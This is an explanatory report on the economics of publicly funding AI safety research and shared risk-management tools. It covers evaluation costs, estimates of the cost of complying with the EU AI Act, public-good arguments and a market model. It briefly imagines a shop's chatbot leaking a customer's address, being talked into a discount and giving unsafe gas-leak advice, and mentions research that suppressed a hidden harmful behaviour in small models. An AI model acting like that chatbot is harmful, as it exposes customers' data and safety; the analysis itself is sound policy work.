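# Public funding of AI safety research and shared risk-management tools

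## What it costs to reduce AI risks, and what can be shared

When a government funds AI safety research and shared risk-management tools, it pays once for work that many organisations would otherwise pay for separately. Part of the money goes to open safety research, whose results, code or data anyone may use. The rest pays for the tools, which include software, guidance, checklists, templates and test facilities that help an organisation find, measure or reduce the risks of its AI. Supporters expect that if precautions cost less, organisations will take more of them and AI will do less harm. How far this can work depends on what precautions cost and how much of that cost comes from firms duplicating the same work.

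A mitigation is any step that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. The organisations that pay for mitigation include developers, which train or substantially modify AI models, and deployers, which use someone else's model in their own product or work. Far more ordinary businesses are deployers than developers. ISED, the Canadian industry department, prepared its *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from a 2025 workshop of the G7 countries. The toolkit is mainly for small deployers, and one of its examples is a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

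A hypothetical firm with forty staff sells kitchen appliances online. It buys access to a large model from a developer and connects the model to its order records and returns policy. The assistant might promise a refund that the firm does not offer, or give one customer another customer's address. A stranger might persuade it to give a discount. It might tell someone with a leaking gas hob to tighten the fitting and keep cooking.

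The developer has already partly addressed this by filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples) to decline harmful requests. The firm can then try the assistant in a closed test environment, release it to a few customers first, screen its answers with a filter, watch the logs and tell staff when to take over. All of these measures except the last appear in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a report by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It summarises what twenty organisations told the OECD about their own practices.

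### Five kinds of cost

Reducing AI risks takes money, staff time and computing, and it can make a product worse. Some of the costs are fixed, such as the cost of writing a set of tests, which someone pays once no matter how many people use them. Others are marginal, meaning that each additional use adds to them, as when someone runs those tests on another model. Sharing mostly reduces fixed costs.

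| Cost | For the appliance seller | Fixed or marginal | What sharing can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knowing which failures matter and what to do about them | Fixed to learn, marginal to apply | Guidance and training material |
| Engineering | Filters, logs, access limits, handover to staff | Fixed for general code, marginal to fit it to a product | Most of the general code |
| Computing for evaluations | Model fees for every test run | Marginal | Results for the bought-in model, and cheaper test designs |
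| Documentation and legal compliance | Working out which rules apply, keeping records, notifying customers | Fixed for interpretation and templates, marginal for each system | Standards, templates, official guidance |
| Lost performance | Refused questions, slower replies | Marginal, at every use | Nothing directly; research may find better methods |

Small firms complain about the cost of expertise. Participants in the G7 workshop told ISED that they often lacked the technical staff to put international guidance into practice. Estimates from the European Union cover part of this cost. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that build or use AI to make sure their staff understand it well enough. In a survey for the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), 36% of respondents put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at up to €50,000. Large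 companies were over-represented, and the Commission's staff settled on an average of up to €1,000 per company and proposed dropping the requirement.

Lost performance is easy to forget because nobody sends an invoice for it. Writers on AI safety use the term safety tax for the extra cost or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with an unsafe equivalent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the appliance seller's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a year and that a second model checks each one for half a penny. The checking costs £500. If the checker wrongly blocks 2% of the conversations and staff must deal with those at £4 each, the firm pays another £8,000. A free copy of the same checker would save the firm the engineering and leave the £8,000 where it was. Research that halved the checker's errors would save this firm £4,000 a year, and save something for every other firm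 that used the method. Free tools and open research therefore reduce different costs. (The safety tax also affects competition between developers, which is a separate matter from its size.)

### The price of a test

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For the appliance seller, the closest public example is TAU-bench Airline, which gives 50 airline customer-service tasks to an AI agent, a model that can act through other software, for instance by changing a booking, as well as write text. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found in a public leaderboard's cost records that one run of this test cost a median of $22 in model fees, and at most $180. Running one agent through all the tests Ndzomga selected from the leaderboard, most of them in coding, science and web browsing, cost a median of roughly $800.

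A small firm can afford the median $22 for one run of the airline test, but one run gives little assurance because it shows only that the agent succeeded once. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an agent whose score on this family of tests fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. Eight runs of the airline test would still be affordable, costing about $176 at the median and $1,440 for the most expensive configuration.

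The test itself may be faulty, though. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in their original version. Finding and repairing such faults takes skilled people rather than model fees, and it only has to be done once. So firms can likely share the expensive part of this type of evaluation.

Machine-learning research has a precedent in NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that design neural networks automatically. Computing its table of results in advance took more than 100 years of processing time on specialised chips. Without the table, each comparison of two methods would have taken other researchers from one hour to more than a hundred hours on a graphics processor.

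Testing the most capable models on long tasks is expensive. Hugging Face estimates that one evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the source of the airline figures, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once, and running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, from the research group FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

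These prices have not fallen across the board even though models are getting cheaper, because testers keep moving to newer models and longer tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, had stayed roughly constant, while for some models it had climbed into the thousands of dollars. *EarlyEval* (2026) reported that a single pass of a related test that includes images cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three recent models, and a team improving a product may want dozens of passes.

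Better test design recovers some of this cost. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to separate good agents from bad. That cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and left the ranking of agents largely intact. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) ended tests once the answer was statistically clear enough, which in one case saved 80% of the computing. But *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes how capable the agent appears. A test with a low cap can therefore make a system look less capable than it is, which matters much more when testing for a dangerous capability than for the ability to handle a refund query.

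The other obvious way to save money is to stop repeating tests. A developer pays for a set of runs, then a university group, an auditor and a journalist each pay to repeat some of them, and Hugging Face notes that almost none of the detailed output reaches the next team in a form it can use. Publishing that output would help, but it would help a deployer less than one might hope, because an agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that controls the model's tools, memory and retries. Ndzomga tried to predict agents' full scores from a selection of tasks. When the agents had scaffolds that hadn't been used to fit the prediction, their predicted order stayed close to the true one, with a correlation of at least 0.90, but the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 90% to 65%. The appliance seller can probably use other people's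 results to choose a model, but they are a poor guide to how often its own assistant will go wrong.

### What the EU AI Act costs a small firm

Of the costs of reducing AI risks, compliance has the most precise-looking estimates and the least agreement. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a machine. Those duties fall mainly on the "provider", the Act's word for whoever builds and markets a system, which can include a small firm that builds its product on another company's model. The appliance seller would ordinarily be exempt from them, and its main duty under the Act would be to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Its compliance costs would be much higher if it sold a version of the assistant that sorted job applications.

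That cost has been in dispute since 2021, when the Commission proposed the law. In a supporting study, CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system for a company that met none of the requirements already. A quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs and checks its products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, quotes the study's first-year total for a 50-person company with one product as €216,000 to €319,000. The Commission's own impact assessment put the theoretical maximum at about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

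Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, put the cost to a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. The study's researchers objected. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), they argued that the €31 billion came from applying their 17% figure to all investment in AI. They had assumed that a tenth of systems would be high-risk and that most firms would already be doing some of what the law required. They guessed that the €400,000 was the sum of €330,000 and €71,400. An EU official told Tech Monitor instead that it was one expert's maximum for a company of 100 people, drawn from the medical-device sector.

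The dispute over arithmetic reflected a deeper disagreement about whether to count the quality system at all. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended counting it. Commission staff answered that including it would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. Each position is reasonable for some firms. A maker of medical devices has procedures to build on, but a young software company with eleven employees very likely has none, so the €10,000 figure is misleading for that company.

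Newer estimates have not settled much. Commission staff conceded in November 2025 that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, since most of the Act did not yet apply. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, by Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), director general of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, puts initial costs at €320,000 to €600,000 for a firm of 50 making AI for a product such as a machine or medical device, with up to €150,000 a year after that. The lower figure is attributed to the 2021 study and is almost exactly the top of that study's range. The upper figure is attributed to a 2025 study by the German AI Association and matches the sum of three items in it: €200,000 for certification, €100,000 for staff and €300,000 in operating costs, which are annual and so should not count as initial. The German study, as OECD's *Making digital regulation work* describes it, is based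 on interviews with 23 AI providers. These include the defence company Helsing and the model developer Mistral, neither of which is a typical small firm.

It is also uncertain how many firms will face these costs. The Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe assessed 628 German AI startups from their public descriptions, using a language model and then human reviewers, and found that 25.4% of those it could classify had a high-risk product. The institute counted startups rather than applications, and graded each startup by its riskiest use. The startups had 2,451 uses between them, so the share of applications that are high-risk could be lower than 25.4%. The share of startups is arguably more useful for estimating the cost to small firms.

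The Commission's paper contains one piece of evidence about sharing. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that show a company how to meet the law. European standards bodies write them once for everyone, but they are late. Commission staff asked companies that had promised to comply early what would happen without the standards, and derived an average cost increase of 34%. This estimate is shaky. A fifth of respondents expected a rise of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50% to 80%, and about 27% expected 20% to 50%; the others gave no figure. The 34% average counts the top band as 80%, uses the midpoints of the other two, and treats everyone who gave no figure as expecting no rise. Excluding those respondents gives about 57%. The percentages would also fit a group of only fifteen or thirty respondents. Even so, companies that had started the work expected to pay substantially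 more without shared standards.

EU legislators have postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because of the missing standards. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) urges companies not to treat the new date as distant. All the figures for high-risk systems are forecasts until companies have been subject to those duties for a while.

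### Spreading the fixed part

Organisations with many products can spread fixed costs more widely, so one would expect large developers to manage risk more thoroughly than small ones. The OECD found something close to this. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) examined reports from 20 organisations under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which organisations describe their own practices. These organisations ranged from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to small advisory firms and research institutes. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole (OECD, 2025). Watermarks and other technical marks showing where content came from were rare outside some large firms. Smaller organisations concentrated on concerns specific to their sector, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*.

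*Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), a summary by the news service MLex, reports that smaller developers share risk information through client contracts. The OECD's own account links this practice to selling to other businesses, regardless of the developer's size.

This evidence is modest because it comes from only twenty organisations, which volunteered and described themselves. They may also differ greatly from other organisations, as a research institute that files a report with the OECD has little in common with a shop that uses a chatbot. Cost may not fully explain the gap either, since a company whose model reaches hundreds of millions of people has more reason to study effects on society. Still, if small organisations that care enough to volunteer lag behind, those that didn't volunteer are unlikely to be doing better.

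An invented example shows how sharing could narrow the gap. Suppose 200 firms with customer-service assistants each need a suite of tests. Working alone, each firm would spend £50,000 building a suite and £5,000 running it, for a total of £11 million across all the firms. If someone instead built a single suite for £500,000, more carefully than any one firm would, each firm would spend £5,000 adapting it to its own product and £5,000 running it. The total would be £2.5 million, a saving of £8.5 million.

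The number of firms needed to justify the shared suite follows from a short formula. Let *B* be what one firm would spend building its own suite, *S* the cost of the shared one, *a* the cost of fitting it to one firm's product and *r* the cost of running it. With *n* firms, separate suites cost *n*(*B* + *r*) and a shared one costs *S* + *n*(*a* + *r*). The two are equal when

*n* = *S* / (*B* − *a*)

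which here is 500,000 / 45,000, or a little over 11. The shared suite pays for itself once 12 firms use it. The cost of running the tests drops out, because every firm pays it either way.

Each firm still has to pay the fitting cost, and the saving depends heavily on it. If fitting took £40,000 instead of £5,000, the suite would need 50 firms to break even, and with all 200 the saving would shrink from £8.5 million to £1.5 million. At £50,000 there would be no saving with any number of firms. A shared tool that needs a consultant to install it can easily cost about that much to fit. This is one reason why file formats and instructions matter, and why it helps if common testing software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's free tool Inspect, can run the tests without changes.

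The example also assumes that all 200 firms would otherwise have built their own suites. If only 20 would have, separate spending would have been £1.1 million rather than £11 million, and the shared suite raises total spending by £1.4 million. In return, 180 more firms test their assistants. That may be excellent value, but it is a gain in safety, not a saving of £8.5 million.

### What stays with each firm

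After sharing, individual firms still spend £2 million of the £2.5 million on their own products. Part of this goes on data. A general test suite can check whether the appliance seller's assistant, or any other shop's, can be tricked into revealing an address, but checking whether the assistant has the returns policy right requires the firm's own documents. The best test questions are probably ones customers have actually asked, which the firm cannot simply share because they contain names, orders and complaints.

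Judgments that depend on context are also hard to share. The appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify 69 of the 628 startups it assessed, in some cases because the answer depended on where a customer would use the product. Software that plans staff shifts might be low-risk under the AI Act if it uses the expected number of shoppers, but might well be high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. The institute's reviewers concluded that checklists and automatic classification could not replace people who understood both the law and the product. This expertise is the expensive part for a firm that lacks it, and a free template does not provide it.

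The work continues after launch. The appliance seller has to read the logs, notice when the assistant starts to misstate delivery dates after a change to the website, and raise the problem with the developer if the model is the cause. A shared test suite might show that the assistant gives a wrong answer in 2% of test conversations, but someone at the firm has to decide separately whether that rate is acceptable for delivery dates and for gas leaks.

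## Why companies fund too little shared safety work

A shared test suite that costs £500,000 to write and saves each of 200 firms £45,000 is worth far more than it costs, but no single firm would pay to write it. Someone could still write it and cover the cost by selling thirteen copies at £40,000 each. If all the safety work that companies could share were funded this way, governments would have little reason to spend anything on it.

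The economic case for public funding assumes that once someone has produced safety knowledge, others can reuse it at little cost, and that the producer cannot charge everyone who benefits. If both are true, a company that counts only its own returns will spend less on this knowledge than its total benefit to everyone would justify. Economists call something a public good if one party can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to withhold from those who do not pay.

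### Research as information

Economists made this argument about scientific research in general. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Richard Nelson observed that a basic discovery is often useful in fields far from the one the researcher was studying. A company profits only from the uses that suit its own business, so it will skip much of the research that would be worthwhile for society.

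Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, made the argument more general by treating research as the production of information. Passing information on costs very little, so existing information is best given to everyone, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Selling information is difficult too, because a buyer cannot judge its value before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. Any buyer can also copy it and compete with the seller.

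Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor who reads the result and then examines chemically related metals has also used the information and in principle ought to pay for it, as should anyone who benefits from the second discovery. No workable patent law could trace everyone who owes payment. Arrow therefore expected companies to underinvest most in basic research, whose results serve only as material for further research. His remedy was for governments, or other bodies that need not make a profit, to fund it. Charities qualify, and philanthropists do fund AI safety research. Arrow thought governments could probably do no better than base their spending on the returns on past research.

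The premise about charging is weaker than it looked in 1959. In a later essay, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson stood by most of the original argument but conceded that companies have patented some basic results. Whether a producer can charge for knowledge depends partly on the law and partly on whether the producer publishes it. This makes it hard to generalize about AI safety, so the argument needs to be checked against particular kinds of work.

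### Which safety work fits

| Work | Can others reuse it cheaply? | Can the producer withhold it? | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published method for training or testing models | Yes | No | Yes |
| A method the developer keeps secret | Yes, if they learn of it | Mostly, until staff leave for a rival | Partly |
| A test suite sold under licence | Yes | Yes | Weakly, since sales can pay for it |
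| A firm's private tuning data | Seldom | Yes | No |
| A firm's monitoring of its own system | No | Yes | No |
| Expert staff and computing | No, one project's use leaves less for others | Yes | No, though their results may qualify |

Private tuning data consists of examples that a firm uses to adjust a model to its own product, such as an appliance seller's past conversations about its returns policy. These examples are of little use to a shop with a different policy. Similarly, reading the appliance seller's logs helps only the seller and its customers. A firm may fail to prepare tuning data or read its logs because it is careless or short of money, but not because others would benefit for free.

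In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues make much the same distinction between the scarce inputs to safety research (computing, money and specialists) and the knowledge it produces. They add that testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from work that makes AI more capable, but research on making systems more reliable, or on supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided, often improves the product as well.

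Companies have a commercial reason to pay for research that improves their products. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers have refined this method extensively at their own expense. But Trout expects companies to underfund exploratory research, such as attempts to build AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees. That research is expensive at the start, may fail, and would help every developer if it succeeded.

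There is little direct evidence of a shortfall. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more or much more priority than it had. That is a fair indication of opinion in the field, although researchers in most fields would probably welcome more research. The answers also cannot show how much research is missing or whether companies or governments should supply it.

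### A market with one provider and many deployers

Nelson and Arrow wrote about inventors in general. In much of the AI business, one company trains a model and others build products on it, and the two sides can split the safety work between them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out mathematically how they would split it if each company cared only about profit. The model has one provider, which trains the AI, and several competing deployers. They act in this order:

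1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI.
2. The provider negotiates an access fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

Only deployers lose money when an accident happens, through fines or damage to their reputation. Tsoy's example is a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps all deployers, but each of its training examples helps a deployer less than one the deployer has chosen for its own product.

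Working backwards from the last step, Tsoy finds that each deployer follows a simple rule:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k* | The safety training that a deployer pays for itself |
| k_m | The total level of safety at which a deployer stops paying for more |
| n | The provider's safety training, counting the model's starting level as 1 |
| ρ | How well the provider's training carries over to a deployer's product, between 0 and 1 |
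| b | The accident costs, per item sold, that safety training can reduce |
| β | How quickly more training reduces those costs |
| A | How much profit a deployer loses when its cost per item rises |
| λ | What a deployer pays for one more unit of safety training |

A deployer has a target level of safety, k_m, and pays for the difference between that target and what the provider has already supplied, n^ρ. If the provider has reached the target alone, the deployer pays nothing.

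The deployer's target is the safety level where one more unit of safety training costs as much as it saves. Suppose β = 1 and bA/λ = 100. At a safety level of 5, the next unit saves the deployer about four times what it costs, while at 20 it saves only a quarter of its cost. The savings equal the cost at 10, the square root of 100, so the deployer stops there.

The provider has to decide how much to spend on safety during training, before it negotiates with deployers. It loses nothing from accidents, but it can charge deployers a higher fee for safer AI because safer AI is worth more to them. How much higher depends on the provider's bargaining power, φ, which is its share of the gain from a deal. Deployers have no reason to reimburse money the provider has already spent, so it bears the whole cost and gets only its share of the benefit.

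While the deployers are still adding training of their own, and pay a subscription rather than a charge for each use, the provider chooses

n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where m is the number of deployers and λ_p is the provider's price for one more unit of training. To find the level that would be best for the profits of the whole industry, taking the deployers' behaviour as given, one removes φ from the formula. The provider's choice is therefore φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the best level. With bargaining power of 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.5 squared, or a quarter. Charging by use lowers the provider's investment further.

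In a hypothetical market, sixteen appliance sellers use the same AI, each has a safety target of 10, and a unit of training costs the provider and the sellers the same. The provider chooses 16 units when 64 would be best. With ρ = 0.5, each seller's benefit is the square root of the provider's units, so each gets 4 rather than 8 and adds 6 units of its own instead of 2. Safety reaches 10 in both cases, but the companies together pay for 112 units of training instead of 96.

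In this part of the model, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't change the final level of safety, because every deployer makes up the difference. Shared tools should reduce this duplicated spending. The provider's choice affects the final level of safety only when it has so many customers that its own investment takes them past their safety target and they add nothing themselves.

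### Subsidies and free tools

Tsoy considers subsidies that lower the price of safety training for the deployers or for the provider. The model has to be extended to include a free public tool. The simplest extension adds the tool to what the deployers already get from the provider. The results for the invented market are as follows.

| Public help | Provider's training | Free to each deployer | Added by each deployer | Total safety |
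|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Deployers' unit cost halved | 4 | 2 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| Provider's unit cost halved | 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Free tool worth 2 units to each deployer | 16 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Halving λ makes each further step cost the deployers less. It doubles bA/λ to 200, so they raise their target from 10 to √200, or about 14.1. The free tool raises their baseline to 6 but doesn't change the cost of the next step, so they still stop at 10 and keep the savings. The tool would raise the total only if it took them past 10 by itself.

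The subsidy to deployers leads the provider to invest less, because the provider can charge for its training only if it saves deployers from buying their own. Once the deployers' own training is cheaper, the provider cuts back from 16 units to 4, and the sixteen deployers duplicate more of the work. The government pays half of the deployers' bill, which is about 97 units at the original price. Halving the provider's cost instead takes about 32 units of public money and exactly corrects the provider's underinvestment in this example, but safety stays at 10. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of such a subsidy by taxing the companies that gain from it.

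A legal minimum of 14.1 would achieve the same safety as the subsidy to deployers without the public expense. Tsoy warns that strict minimums cut profits, so firms could give up on AI or the provider could leave the market.

The effect of a shared risk-management tool depends largely on whether it gives firms a better starting point or reduces the work each further precaution takes, and many tools will do some of both. Published test results for a popular model are mostly a starting point. Software that lets a firm write and run its own tests in an hour instead of a day reduces the work of every further test, so it should act more like the subsidy.

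The free tool may also do more good than the table suggests. In Tsoy's model, a deployer can buy safety in small units, with no start-up cost. But a firm with forty staff and no AI specialist may face a start-up cost so large that it does nothing. In the invented market, that firm would stay at the provider's safety level of 4 instead of reaching 10, and a usable free tool could raise its level. The 180 firms in the earlier example that would never have built a test suite could be in this position.

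Tsoy has not fitted the model to data, so figures such as "a quarter" illustrate a mechanism rather than estimate its size. The main analysis assumes identical deployers, although Tsoy gets similar results when their costs differ. The model also covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training, not catastrophic risks.

Tsoy's model has a single provider, so it also cannot cover a race between developers, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager have modelled. Tsoy argues informally that competing providers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount. That seems right only if each provider keeps as many customers as before. If two providers had eight appliance sellers each, each provider would choose 4 units instead of 16 under the formula. The model also doesn't allow one developer to copy another's methods, which was Arrow's main concern, so the shortfall could be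 much larger than the model implies for research that a developer publishes.

### When competition produces too much

Tsoy's results also provide an argument against public support. Competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. A seller with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Customers taken from rivals are a gain for the seller but not for the industry, and when all the sellers invest in safety to win them, they spend money to stay level with one another.

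The size of the excess depends on the goal. Suppose the sixteen appliance sellers' products are moderately alike (0.5 on a scale from unrelated at 0 to identical at 1). The sellers choose a level of 10, while Tsoy's formulas put the best level for industry profit at about 4.1. Few governments would want to maximise industry profit, though. Tsoy's broader measure, market welfare, adds what consumers gain from buying the products. By that measure the best level is about 9.4, only slightly below the level the sellers choose.

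Market welfare still leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and including it can reverse the result. If customers suffer uncompensated harm that safety training could eventually eliminate, a level of 10 is too low once that harm exceeds about 16% of the sellers' own avoidable accident costs. If the harm equals those costs, the best level is about 12.9. Harm that training cannot reduce lowers the best level, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them and expose more customers to the remaining risk.

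The appliance seller's share of the harm could differ from one failure to another. A wrongly promised refund mainly costs the shop money, but advice to keep cooking with a leaking gas hob could injure a customer and leave the shop with a much smaller loss, unless a court orders it to pay full compensation.

According to Trout's review of economic research on product safety, firms selling very similar products may take too much care as they compete for customers, while firms whose products differ more tend to take too little. Trout adds that spillovers weaken the motive to compete on safety, because an improvement that rivals can copy will not win customers from them for long.

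This partly reconciles the two sides. Tsoy's deployers overinvest in private training that benefits nobody else, which the public-good argument never covered. Competition gives them no such reason to pay for a method or test that their rivals can immediately use. A government that subsidised all safety spending could pay for work that firms already do to excess. Funding only work that others can reuse would mostly avoid this.

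### Alternatives to grants

Even where companies spend too little, a government need not pay for the research itself. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that the law should require the few most advanced developers to insure against certain catastrophes. If one insurer covered all of them, research that made any of their systems safer would reduce the claims the insurer expected to pay. Because the insurer would benefit from safety improvements at every developer, it would have a reason to fund research that no single developer would. Car insurers do something similar by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

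Trout suggests requiring each developer to carry cover of about $2 billion or more, and would bar developers from using an insurance subsidiary of their own. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or the government would have to make insurance companies create a joint pool. Nuclear power in the United States is the main precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up a safety institute and a mutual insurer. The mutual insures only members of the institute and considers the institute's inspections when setting premiums.

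Insurance can also make people less careful. Arrow noted in 1962 that a fire insurance policy weakens the motive to prevent fires. Trout accepts this but argues that a specialised insurer can more than make up for it by inspecting its customers and refusing cover to careless ones. Insurers' record is mixed. The operators of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance at the time of the accident. Trout also says that insurers do not usually carry out joint safety research.

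Liability law could also weaken the incentive to do research. Where courts ask only whether a company met the normal standards of its industry, a sole insurer might prefer those standards to stay low, since better methods would raise the standard its customers have to meet. An insurer also has little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' existing products. Trout concludes that public grants "remain essential" for exploratory research. Insurance seems more likely to add to grants than to replace them.

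Trout's proposal would do little for the appliance seller. Insurers have begun to cover everyday AI accidents, and Trout takes this as a sign that the market for managing them is working reasonably well. That may be true for firms that can afford the cover and meet its conditions, but insurance does not produce a test suite that 200 shops can use for free.

Governments could also require developers to share some of what researchers need. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose that any company releasing a leading model should also publish a small one, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company would train the small model on the same data as the large one and partly on the large model's output, and anyone could study it. They estimate that a small model with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost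 of training a leading model.

The proposal would be a bargain at that price, provided that discoveries made on small models also apply to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers found a way to suppress a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters. When they transferred it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the behaviour fell from nearly every trial to under 5% of them. Another group transferred similar adjustments to a model with 8 billion. The leading commercial models are far larger, so the proposal's most important assumption, that such findings would apply to them, is still an extrapolation. Someone would also have to pay the researchers who study the small models.

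### Safety as a global public good

Governments, like companies, are tempted to let others fund safety research. A country that pays for the research bears the whole cost, while other countries can use the results and become safer too. Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and several Chinese institutions, examine whether it helps to think of AI safety as a global public good, like a stable climate or the control of infectious disease.

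They describe three patterns of supply, which call for different kinds of spending. Some goods depend on everyone's combined effort, as when countries agree common standards for assessing AI. Others depend on the weakest participant, because a careless developer anywhere could cause harm everywhere. For these, it makes sense to give basic tools to the countries and firms that have least. A third group needs only one success. If one team found a reliable way to prove that an AI system was safe, everyone could use it, so it might be best to concentrate money on the most promising teams. Exploratory research mostly belongs in this third group, while free guidance and tests for small firms better fit the weakest-participant pattern.

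Even if other countries free-ride, the government of a country with a big AI industry may pay for research or standards if it expects enough benefit at home. Blomquist and colleagues add that countries acting separately may still push one another into a race.

Their paper gives as much space to objections as to the idea. One objection is that calling safety everybody's responsibility could make it easier for leading developers, and the states where they are based, to avoid their own responsibility. These companies create much of the risk and have the most power to reduce it. The same objection applies to public funding for precautions that a developer ought to take anyway. It is weaker against funding for research that no single developer has a duty to do.

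Governments also guard their sovereignty, and may hesitate to pay for safety if they think a rival is spending on more powerful AI. Because some safety research also makes AI more capable, a state may refuse to share it for fear of helping competitors. Companies can also exploit this overlap by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work. A public funder would need people with enough technical knowledge to tell the difference.

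Poorer countries have their own reasons to be cautious, since they had little part in creating the risks and may suspect that safety requirements written elsewhere will slow their development, as many feared limits on carbon emissions would. Some critics object to the language of public goods altogether because they think it reduces the state to repairing markets and draws attention away from unequal access.

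The objection most relevant to funding is that companies may make fewer safety advances if they must both share them and pay for them. Blomquist and colleagues leave open how to divide the costs. Grants avoid part of this problem because the public pays for the work it wants to share, but they create another if companies respond by cutting research they would have paid for themselves.

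## Ways for governments to pay for open safety research

A government that wants to pay for shared safety research has to decide who will choose the projects, when researchers will get the money and what they must publish in return. Most programmes use grants, but governments also commission research towards goals they set, employ researchers directly and arrange free computing. They could also offer prizes or promise in advance to buy a result.

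| Method | Who chooses the work | When the money arrives | What researchers must publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive grants | Researchers propose, reviewers select | During the project, often after each month's spending | Whatever the grant terms require | Long applications, short contracts |
| Fund shared with companies and charities | Reviewers, then each funder | As with a grant, or as an investment in a company | Varies between funders | Funders with different terms and interests |
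| Directed programme | The funder sets a goal and commissions the parts | In stages | Whatever each contract requires | The goal may be wrong |
| Government institute | The institute's managers, within ministers' priorities | Through the institute's budget | Whatever the institute decides to release | Dependence on ministers and on developers' cooperation |
| Computing credits | The funder, the supplier or both | Before or during the work | Nothing, unless a grant adds terms | No help with salaries |
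| Prize or purchase commitment | Anyone may try; the funder sets the test | After success | Release can be a condition of payment | Teams need money of their own first |

### Competitive grants

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety grants, paid for research on what could go wrong as hospitals, banks and other institutions come to rely on AI. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, universities, businesses and non-profits submitted more than 300 applications. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the review. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. Each project received up to £200,000, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

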